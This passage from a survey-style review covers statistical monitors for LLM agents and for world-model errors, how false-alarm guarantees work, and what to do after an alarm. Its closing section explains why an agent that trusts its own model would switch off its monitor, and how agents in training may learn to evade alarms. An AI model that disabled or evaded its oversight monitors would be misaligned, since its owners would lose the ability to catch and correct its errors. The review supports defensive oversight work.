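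In both studies, the monitor's performance depended heavily on the verifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the probabilities that the agent's own language model had given to its words, the share of failures detected fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm level near 30%.

The verifier can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) used a stream of reference observations to detect drift in a language-model judge. A rolling test common in industry raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the drift-free streams on two datasets. On one of those datasets, an e-process raised false alarms in about 3% of the drift-free streams and detected 97% of the drifts.

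Testing whether a run will succeed is different from testing whether the world model is right. Even if the courier's model is right, a tenth of its jobs will fail. A good run-level monitor would flag many of those jobs, although the model needs no correction. If the true success rate is 0.8, the model is wrong, but most runs still succeed. E-valuator also starts afresh with each run, so it doesn't add up, across runs, the small excess of failures that would expose the error.

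Its guarantee also holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. That condition may fail when a website changes its layout or a tool starts to return different data, and the limit on false alarms would then no longer be guaranteed. The agent's world model is also most likely to need checking after such changes.

### Watching an agent's steps

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor closer to the ones for robots. It records the text, tool use and timing of each step, and a small network trained on healthy runs predicts the next record. A CUSUM adds up the standardised prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a level set from other healthy runs. The study covers 2,823 runs with four language models and three kinds of agent software.

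The alarm level didn't carry over between language models. After calibration on one model, the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs with another, and its AUROC was 0.53. Recalibration on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. Natural failures were also much harder to detect than the ones Dubey had injected. For these, the monitors ranked runs no better than chance without recalibration and caught one of three fabricated results.

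Here too, runs often fail before the monitor detects a problem. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error. With false alarms capped at 5%, the monitor detected 4.8% of the failures, though it caught about half of the failures that left at least nine steps to collect evidence.

On some tasks, a fixed rule worked better than any surprise signal. A program that recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17%. The rule needs no threshold because a correct run can't break it, but it works only when the answer can be recomputed.

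The table shows how each method sets its alarm level and whether a theorem limits its false alarms.

| Method | Source of the alarm level | Guaranteed limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | inequality computed from the model | no |
| Hong | tuned on normal steps | no |
| Hansen and Wang | none proposed | no |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | scores of correct predictions | no |
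| Dubey, CUSUM | healthy runs | no |
| Monroy Muñoz and colleagues | 1/α | yes, for the chosen quality score |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | successful earlier runs | yes, if new runs are like them |
| Schirmer and colleagues | labelled earlier runs | yes, if new runs are like them |
| *Who Drifted* | e-process | yes, for drift in the judge |

### Testing what a language agent predicts

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable language models notice when their surroundings contradict their expectations, by leaving complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, they read in over 90% of attempts that a certain command would return the full solution, but used the command in fewer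 than 7%. Agents that ignore useful surprises may well ignore warnings too, which is a reason to compare expectations with observations outside the agent.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that an agent investigating its environment must predict how the environment will respond to its actions, and that properties of the agent's own text can't replace these predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) looked for steps where a model's written reasoning contained an explicit prediction of the environment's next response, and compared those predictions with the real responses. The predictions were correct 69.9% of the time before the model was trained as a world model, and 78.3% afterwards.

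Those figures are averages over finished runs, but a monitor could bet on the same data as it arrives. Suppose the agent's owner expects 78.3% of the predictions to be correct, but a software update lowers the real figure to 69.9% before monitoring starts. If the predictions are independent, the best bet has a growth rate of about 0.019, so an alarm at α = 1% would take about 240 predictions. An agent that attached a probability to each prediction would give the monitor more information.

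The agent also chooses when to record a prediction. If it records only obvious ones, its accuracy will look high even if its model is poor elsewhere. *WMLLM* (2026) prevents this by requiring an agent to predict the result of each proposed solution before trying it. The prediction errors are used to train the agent, and a monitor could also use them to decide when to stop the agent.

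## What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm shows the courier's owner that the model is wrong, but not whether the cause is a closed bridge, bad weather or a faulty parcel scanner. The courier still has to act, and it normally chooses actions by comparing predictions from the model that has just failed. Every response to an alarm therefore has to rely on something other than that model.

### Stopping, falling back and handing over

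Stopping is safe if the stopped state is harmless. The courier can stop safely between jobs, because it loses nothing by declining the next offer and needs no forecast to do so. Stopping halfway through a job may do harm. Suppose the courier would lose 10 by abandoning a parcel on the road. If it continues, it still has a 0.8 probability of success, and so loses 0.4 on average. It should then finish the job before stopping. Similarly, a hopping robot that cuts its motors in mid-air falls over. Designers have to decide in advance how an agent should stop at each stage of a task, because an agent that works this out after the alarm would be using the discredited model.

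The alarm must also come early enough to prevent the action. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes software that blocks an agent's action before it runs from software that lets the action run and withholds the result. Only blocking helps if the action is irreversible, such as a payment. If the checking software itself breaks down, a "fail-closed" design refuses all actions and a "fail-open" design allows them all. Failing closed suits an agent that makes payments, but it could cause an accident if the agent is steering a vehicle at speed.

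A fallback, such as a simpler plan or a second agent, is safe only if it doesn't share the error. An older route doesn't help the courier if it crosses the same closed bridge. A second copy of the same model is a weak fallback for this reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two language-model agents fail together when one hands its work to the other. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, a third of them with the same model in both roles, and scored the results with fixed code. With the same model in both roles, both agents failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, that overlap means both fail on about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff itself, but using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between the two agents' failures.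 Choosing that model from a different vendor brought no further significant reduction.

Handing control to a person is safe if the person is available, understands the situation and has better information than the agent. An owner who consults the same outdated road map will repeat the courier's mistake. The agent should send the failed predictions along with the alarm so the owner can look for a pattern. It also needs a fallback to use until the owner responds.

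### Caution that grows with the misfit

An agent can also keep working but choose more cautiously. Lanzani describes an agent whose caution increases as its models explain the past less well. The agent has a set of models, which it weights by Bayesian updating, and gives each action the value

average over models q of: minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × KL divergence from p to q].

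One can picture an opponent who replaces each model q with a worse distribution p, but is penalised for moving away from q. The number λ measures how concerned the agent is that its models are wrong. If λ is close to zero, the penalty is so high that the opponent changes almost nothing, and the agent maximises its ordinary expected payoff. If λ is large, the penalty is low, so the opponent can move far from the model and the agent prepares for nearly the worst case.

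The courier has only one model, under which a job is worth 0.3. At λ = 0.111, the opponent lowers the success rate from 0.9 to about 0.81. The expected payoff drops to −0.36 and the penalty adds 0.36 back, so accepting the job is worth the same as declining it. The courier accepts jobs when λ is below 0.111 and declines them when it is above.

The agent sets λ from its record after t periods:

λ = LLR/(c × t).

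LLR is the log-likelihood ratio between the best-fitting distribution in a much wider set and the best-fitting of the agent's own models. The constant c determines how much misfit the agent tolerates. Lanzani calls an agent that uses this rule statistically sophisticated. A lenient agent's λ becomes negligible compared with LLR/t, while a demanding agent's λ becomes far larger than LLR/t, for example when it equals LLR/√t.

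The table shows what each type of courier would earn per job offered in the long run. The sophisticated courier uses c = 0.05, and the demanding one uses λ = LLR/√t.

| True success rate | Lenient | Sophisticated | Demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (model correct) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.88 (harmless error) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.8 (harmful error) | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0 |

The lenient courier's concern fades whatever happens, so it acts like the Bayesian courier and keeps accepting jobs at a loss. Lanzani proves that if a lenient agent with a wrong model settles on one action, it is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In one of his examples, an agent can bet 1 on heads or tails, or stay out. One of its models gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. A Bayesian agent comes to believe the 0.4 model, which fits the data better, and bets on tails. It loses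 0.2 per round on average, when it could stay out and lose nothing.

The demanding courier has the opposite problem. At a true rate of 0.88, the LLR grows by only about 0.002 per accepted job, but that is still faster than √t. After roughly 2,800 jobs, λ passes 0.111, and the courier then declines a growing share of profitable jobs. If a demanding agent's models are even slightly wrong, it can settle only on an action that is best in the worst case they do not rule out.

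The sophisticated courier's λ approaches the average misfit per job divided by c. At a true rate of 0.88, λ approaches about 0.04, so the courier keeps accepting jobs. At 0.8, λ would approach about 0.89 if the courier accepted every job, so the courier declines most of them. Lanzani proves that for any margin, however small, there is a value of c for which the agent's long-run average payoff is at most that margin below what its safest action guarantees and, if its models are correct or nearly so, at most that margin below what the best action would earn. In some problems, every rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding lacks one of these two guarantees.

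The right c depends on the problem. If c is below about 0.019, even the sophisticated courier would decline some jobs at a true rate of 0.88. The proof also assumes that a single model fits best whatever the agent does, and that observations from one action reveal what the models predict for the others. This excludes problems like the courier's, where trips by road provide no information about the tunnel.

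At a true rate of 0.8, the sophisticated courier never settles on accepting or declining jobs. A declined job brings no surprise but still adds to t, so λ falls until the courier accepts again, and further failures then push λ back up. In the long run it accepts about one job in eight. Lanzani finds the same pattern in a model of a central bank. The bank's models predict the effects of a conservative policy well, but don't account for an aggressive policy making inflation more variable. While the bank follows the conservative policy, its concern fades, so it tries the aggressive one, sees outcomes its models explain badly and switches back. If c is small enough, neither policy can last. The bank has little reason to break the cycle, because the values it assigns to the two policies converge.

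Caution limits the loss from a wrong model but does not correct the model. In the betting example, a sophisticated agent with c below 0.2 ends up staying out and never discovers that betting on heads would earn 0.2 per round. Lanzani shows that caution can even make an error worse for the buyer who sees no link between asking price and quality. The buyer already bids too low, and concern about the model pushes the bids towards zero, since a bid of zero has a certain payoff. The method also can't prepare the agent for an outcome that has probability zero under all its models, because the penalty for considering it would be infinite.

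### Which wrong models survive replacement

The agent needs another model to correct the error. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent with an initial model and one rival. The agent calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the whole record under the rival divided by its probability under the initial model. Each probability is an average over the model's parameter values, weighted by their prior probabilities. The agent switches to the rival if the factor exceeds a threshold, for example 20, and switches back if the factor falls below 1/20.

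A courier that compares its model's 0.9 with a rival model's 0.8 would switch after about 67 jobs on average if the rival model is right. But an agent can keep some wrong models even after comparing them with the true one. In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. Average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, and the cost of effort is effort × (effort + 0.5). True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort level is 1, which earns an average of 2.5 after subtracting the cost of effort.

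Suppose the artist is sure that his talent is 2 and estimates demand from sales. After disappointing sales, he concludes that demand is low and reduces his effort to 0. His sales then average 2, which is what his model predicts with a demand of 1. The true model predicts the same sales at this effort, so new sales can't provide any further evidence for it over his model. He earns 2 per period and has no reason to switch.

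An artist who is sure that his talent is 0 eventually switches models. At an effort of 1, he infers from his sales that demand is 4, which makes an effort of 2 look best. At an effort of 2, he infers that demand is 3, which makes an effort of 1 look best. He keeps alternating, and no single level of demand fits his sales at both efforts. Evidence for the true model therefore accumulates until it passes the threshold, however high.

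Ba proves that a model can survive against every possible rival only if it can lead the agent to a stable self-confirming equilibrium, where all its predictions about the chosen actions come true. The agent must also start with a prior weight of more than one divided by the threshold on the parameter values that support this equilibrium, or more than 5% for a threshold of 20. With less, some rival could displace the model before the agent reaches the equilibrium. If the agent considers only small variations within one family of models, such as slightly different straight lines, even a model that fits badly can survive.

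*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, shows that an agent that considers an unlimited number of rivals may abandon even the true model, because some rival will fit the noise better. A cap on the number of rivals and a high enough threshold for switching solve this. By Ville's inequality, if the current model is exactly true, each rival's Bayes factor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With ten rivals, a threshold of 200 therefore keeps the total chance of leaving the true model at or below 5%.

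An agent can also reject a model without having a better one. *Learning and Model Validation* (Cho and Kasa, 2015) describes an agent that repeatedly tests whether its current model is well specified. If the model fails, the agent draws a new one at random. The draw may favour models with better past forecasts, but every model keeps some chance of selection.

In one simulation, a central bank wants low inflation and low unemployment. Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment in the simulated economy, so the bank gains nothing by aiming for higher inflation. The bank has two models, both misspecified. One treats the correlation between inflation and unemployment as a trade-off the bank can exploit, which leads it to an inflation rate of 5%. The other contains no trade-off and implies an inflation target of zero. When the bank averaged the models by Bayesian updating, it eventually became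 convinced of the harmful one. When it instead tested models and replaced those it rejected, a run of unusual shocks led it to reject the harmful model, and it then kept the other.

This good result was partly luck. Each model can adapt to the data that its own policy generates, so in the long run each can pass the test. Cho and Kasa therefore describe rejections as, in a sense, false alarms, which happen when chance drives the estimates far from their usual values. The average time before a rejection grows roughly like exp(S/ε), where ε is the speed at which the agent updates its estimates and S measures how hard the model is to reject. At ε = 0.1, a model with S = 1.5 lasts about 150 times as long on average as one with S = 1. As ε shrinks, the agent uses the model with the largest S almost all the time. S does not measure whether the model leads to good decisions, and in another of their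 examples the bank ends up with the wrong model.

The courier would keep believing that the tunnel is dangerous under both rules, because the courier never goes there. The main difference is that Ba's agent gives up its model only if a rival model fits better. Cho and Kasa's agent can abandon a bad model without a better rival, but may replace it with another bad model.

### Restarting the monitor

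After replacing the model, the owner needs a new monitor for the new model, and this monitor can also raise false alarms. If the owner tests ten correct models in turn, each with a new monitor at α = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 40%. To keep the total chance at 5%, the owner must divide that 5% among the monitors.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use such a budget for a related purpose. Their system lets a learning program change itself only if a statistical test shows that the change is an improvement. If the permitted probability of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is δ, the kth test gets

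δ/(k × (k + 1)).

These shares add up to δ, however many tests follow. For δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%. If the owner uses the same shares for the courier's monitors, the first takes about 83 jobs to detect an error of the usual size and the tenth about 173. The loss of power is worse if the number of observations is limited. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with at most 512 observations, their test's chance of accepting a certain small improvement falls from 29% at a level of 5% to under 5% at the tenth test's level.

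The shares can easily add up to more than the budget. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that the schedule δ/(2k × ln²(k + 1)) adds up to about 1.69 × δ, so a budget of 5% becomes about 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with about 3.39 corrects this. Wu and colleagues include failed and interrupted tests in the count k, and warn that restarting the software must not silently reset k to 1. An owner who expects to replace models indefinitely can instead control the average run length and accept occasional false alarms.

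The new monitor also needs new data. If the owner re-estimates the courier's success rate from the record that caused the alarm, the new model will naturally fit that record. The estimate will also be biased, because the alarm goes off when failures happen to be frequent. With the bet on 0.8 and α = 1%, an alarm at job 50 requires at least 13 failures, so the owner would estimate a success rate of 0.74 or less even if the true rate were 0.8 or 0.9. The courier would then decline every job and collect no outcomes that could correct the estimate. To prevent this, the owner has to let the courier do some trial jobs, preferably low-stakes ones.

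An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why fresh data matter. They trained an image classifier, chose each proposed update by its accuracy on one set of images, and then tested each update on 25,000 draws from a separate pool. The first update raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the images used to choose it and by 11.9 in the test, so the system adopted it. The second appeared to gain 0.4 points on the images used to choose it, but in the test it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405 new ones, so the system kept the existing version.

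After an alarm, the agent should stay with the fallback until a replacement model passes its test. It should not return to the old model, because that model has just failed. Keeping the old version is a sensible default when someone proposes an improvement to a working system. Sengupta's agent uses the same default, keeping its existing configuration if the evidence is too weak or the error budget has run out.

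### Who may clear the alarm

An alarm latches if it stays on until someone clears it. The false-alarm guarantee covers whether wealth ever reaches the threshold, and once it has, later outcomes can't change that. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply this reasoning to a certificate that an agent is reliable enough. Their software issues the certificate when the evidence reaches a threshold and never withdraws it. In one test the certificate remained in force through 340 consecutive failures. The certificate correctly records past evidence, but it would be dangerous to read it as a statement about the agent's present condition. A latched alarm has the opposite fault, since it may keep the courier idle after the bridge has reopened.

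An alarm that clears itself is usually worse than one that stays on. The courier's wealth is at least 100 but below 200 when the alarm goes off, so six successes in a row are enough to bring it back under 100. Such runs are common even at a true success rate of 0.8, so the courier would soon return to work with the same wrong model. If the courier stops completely, its wealth doesn't change, so some information from outside has to end the pause anyway.

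How long an alarm should stay on depends on the response it triggers. If the alarm only makes the courier check a road map, the courier can clear it after checking. If the alarm stops jobs that could cause serious harm, a person should clear it after finding the cause or approving a tested replacement, and the next monitor should then use the next share of the budget.

The agent shouldn't set the threshold or clear serious alarms itself. The courier calculates as if its model were certainly right, so it counts every alarm as false and every pause of 100 jobs as a loss of 30. If it maximised its expected earnings, it would therefore switch the monitor off, even without any intention to deceive. Similarly, if alarms lower an agent's reward during training, it may learn to avoid them by choosing actions whose outcomes the monitor can't score, instead of by improving its model.

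Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that the learning program can't change. Sengupta similarly separates the tests that guide a coding agent's search for a repair from the tests that measure the final result. The agent writes the first set from a bug report, and the system admits a test only if the unrepaired code fails it. A repair can pass these tests and still be wrong, so the agent never uses the second set in its search.

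The agent can still help with monitoring. For example, it may notice that its failures happen on rainy days and propose a bet on that pattern. If the bet is fair, even a poor suggestion doesn't weaken the false-alarm guarantee. The owner can put half of the initial wealth on the agent's bets and half on bets the agent can't influence. This split delays the alarm by at most about 16 jobs.
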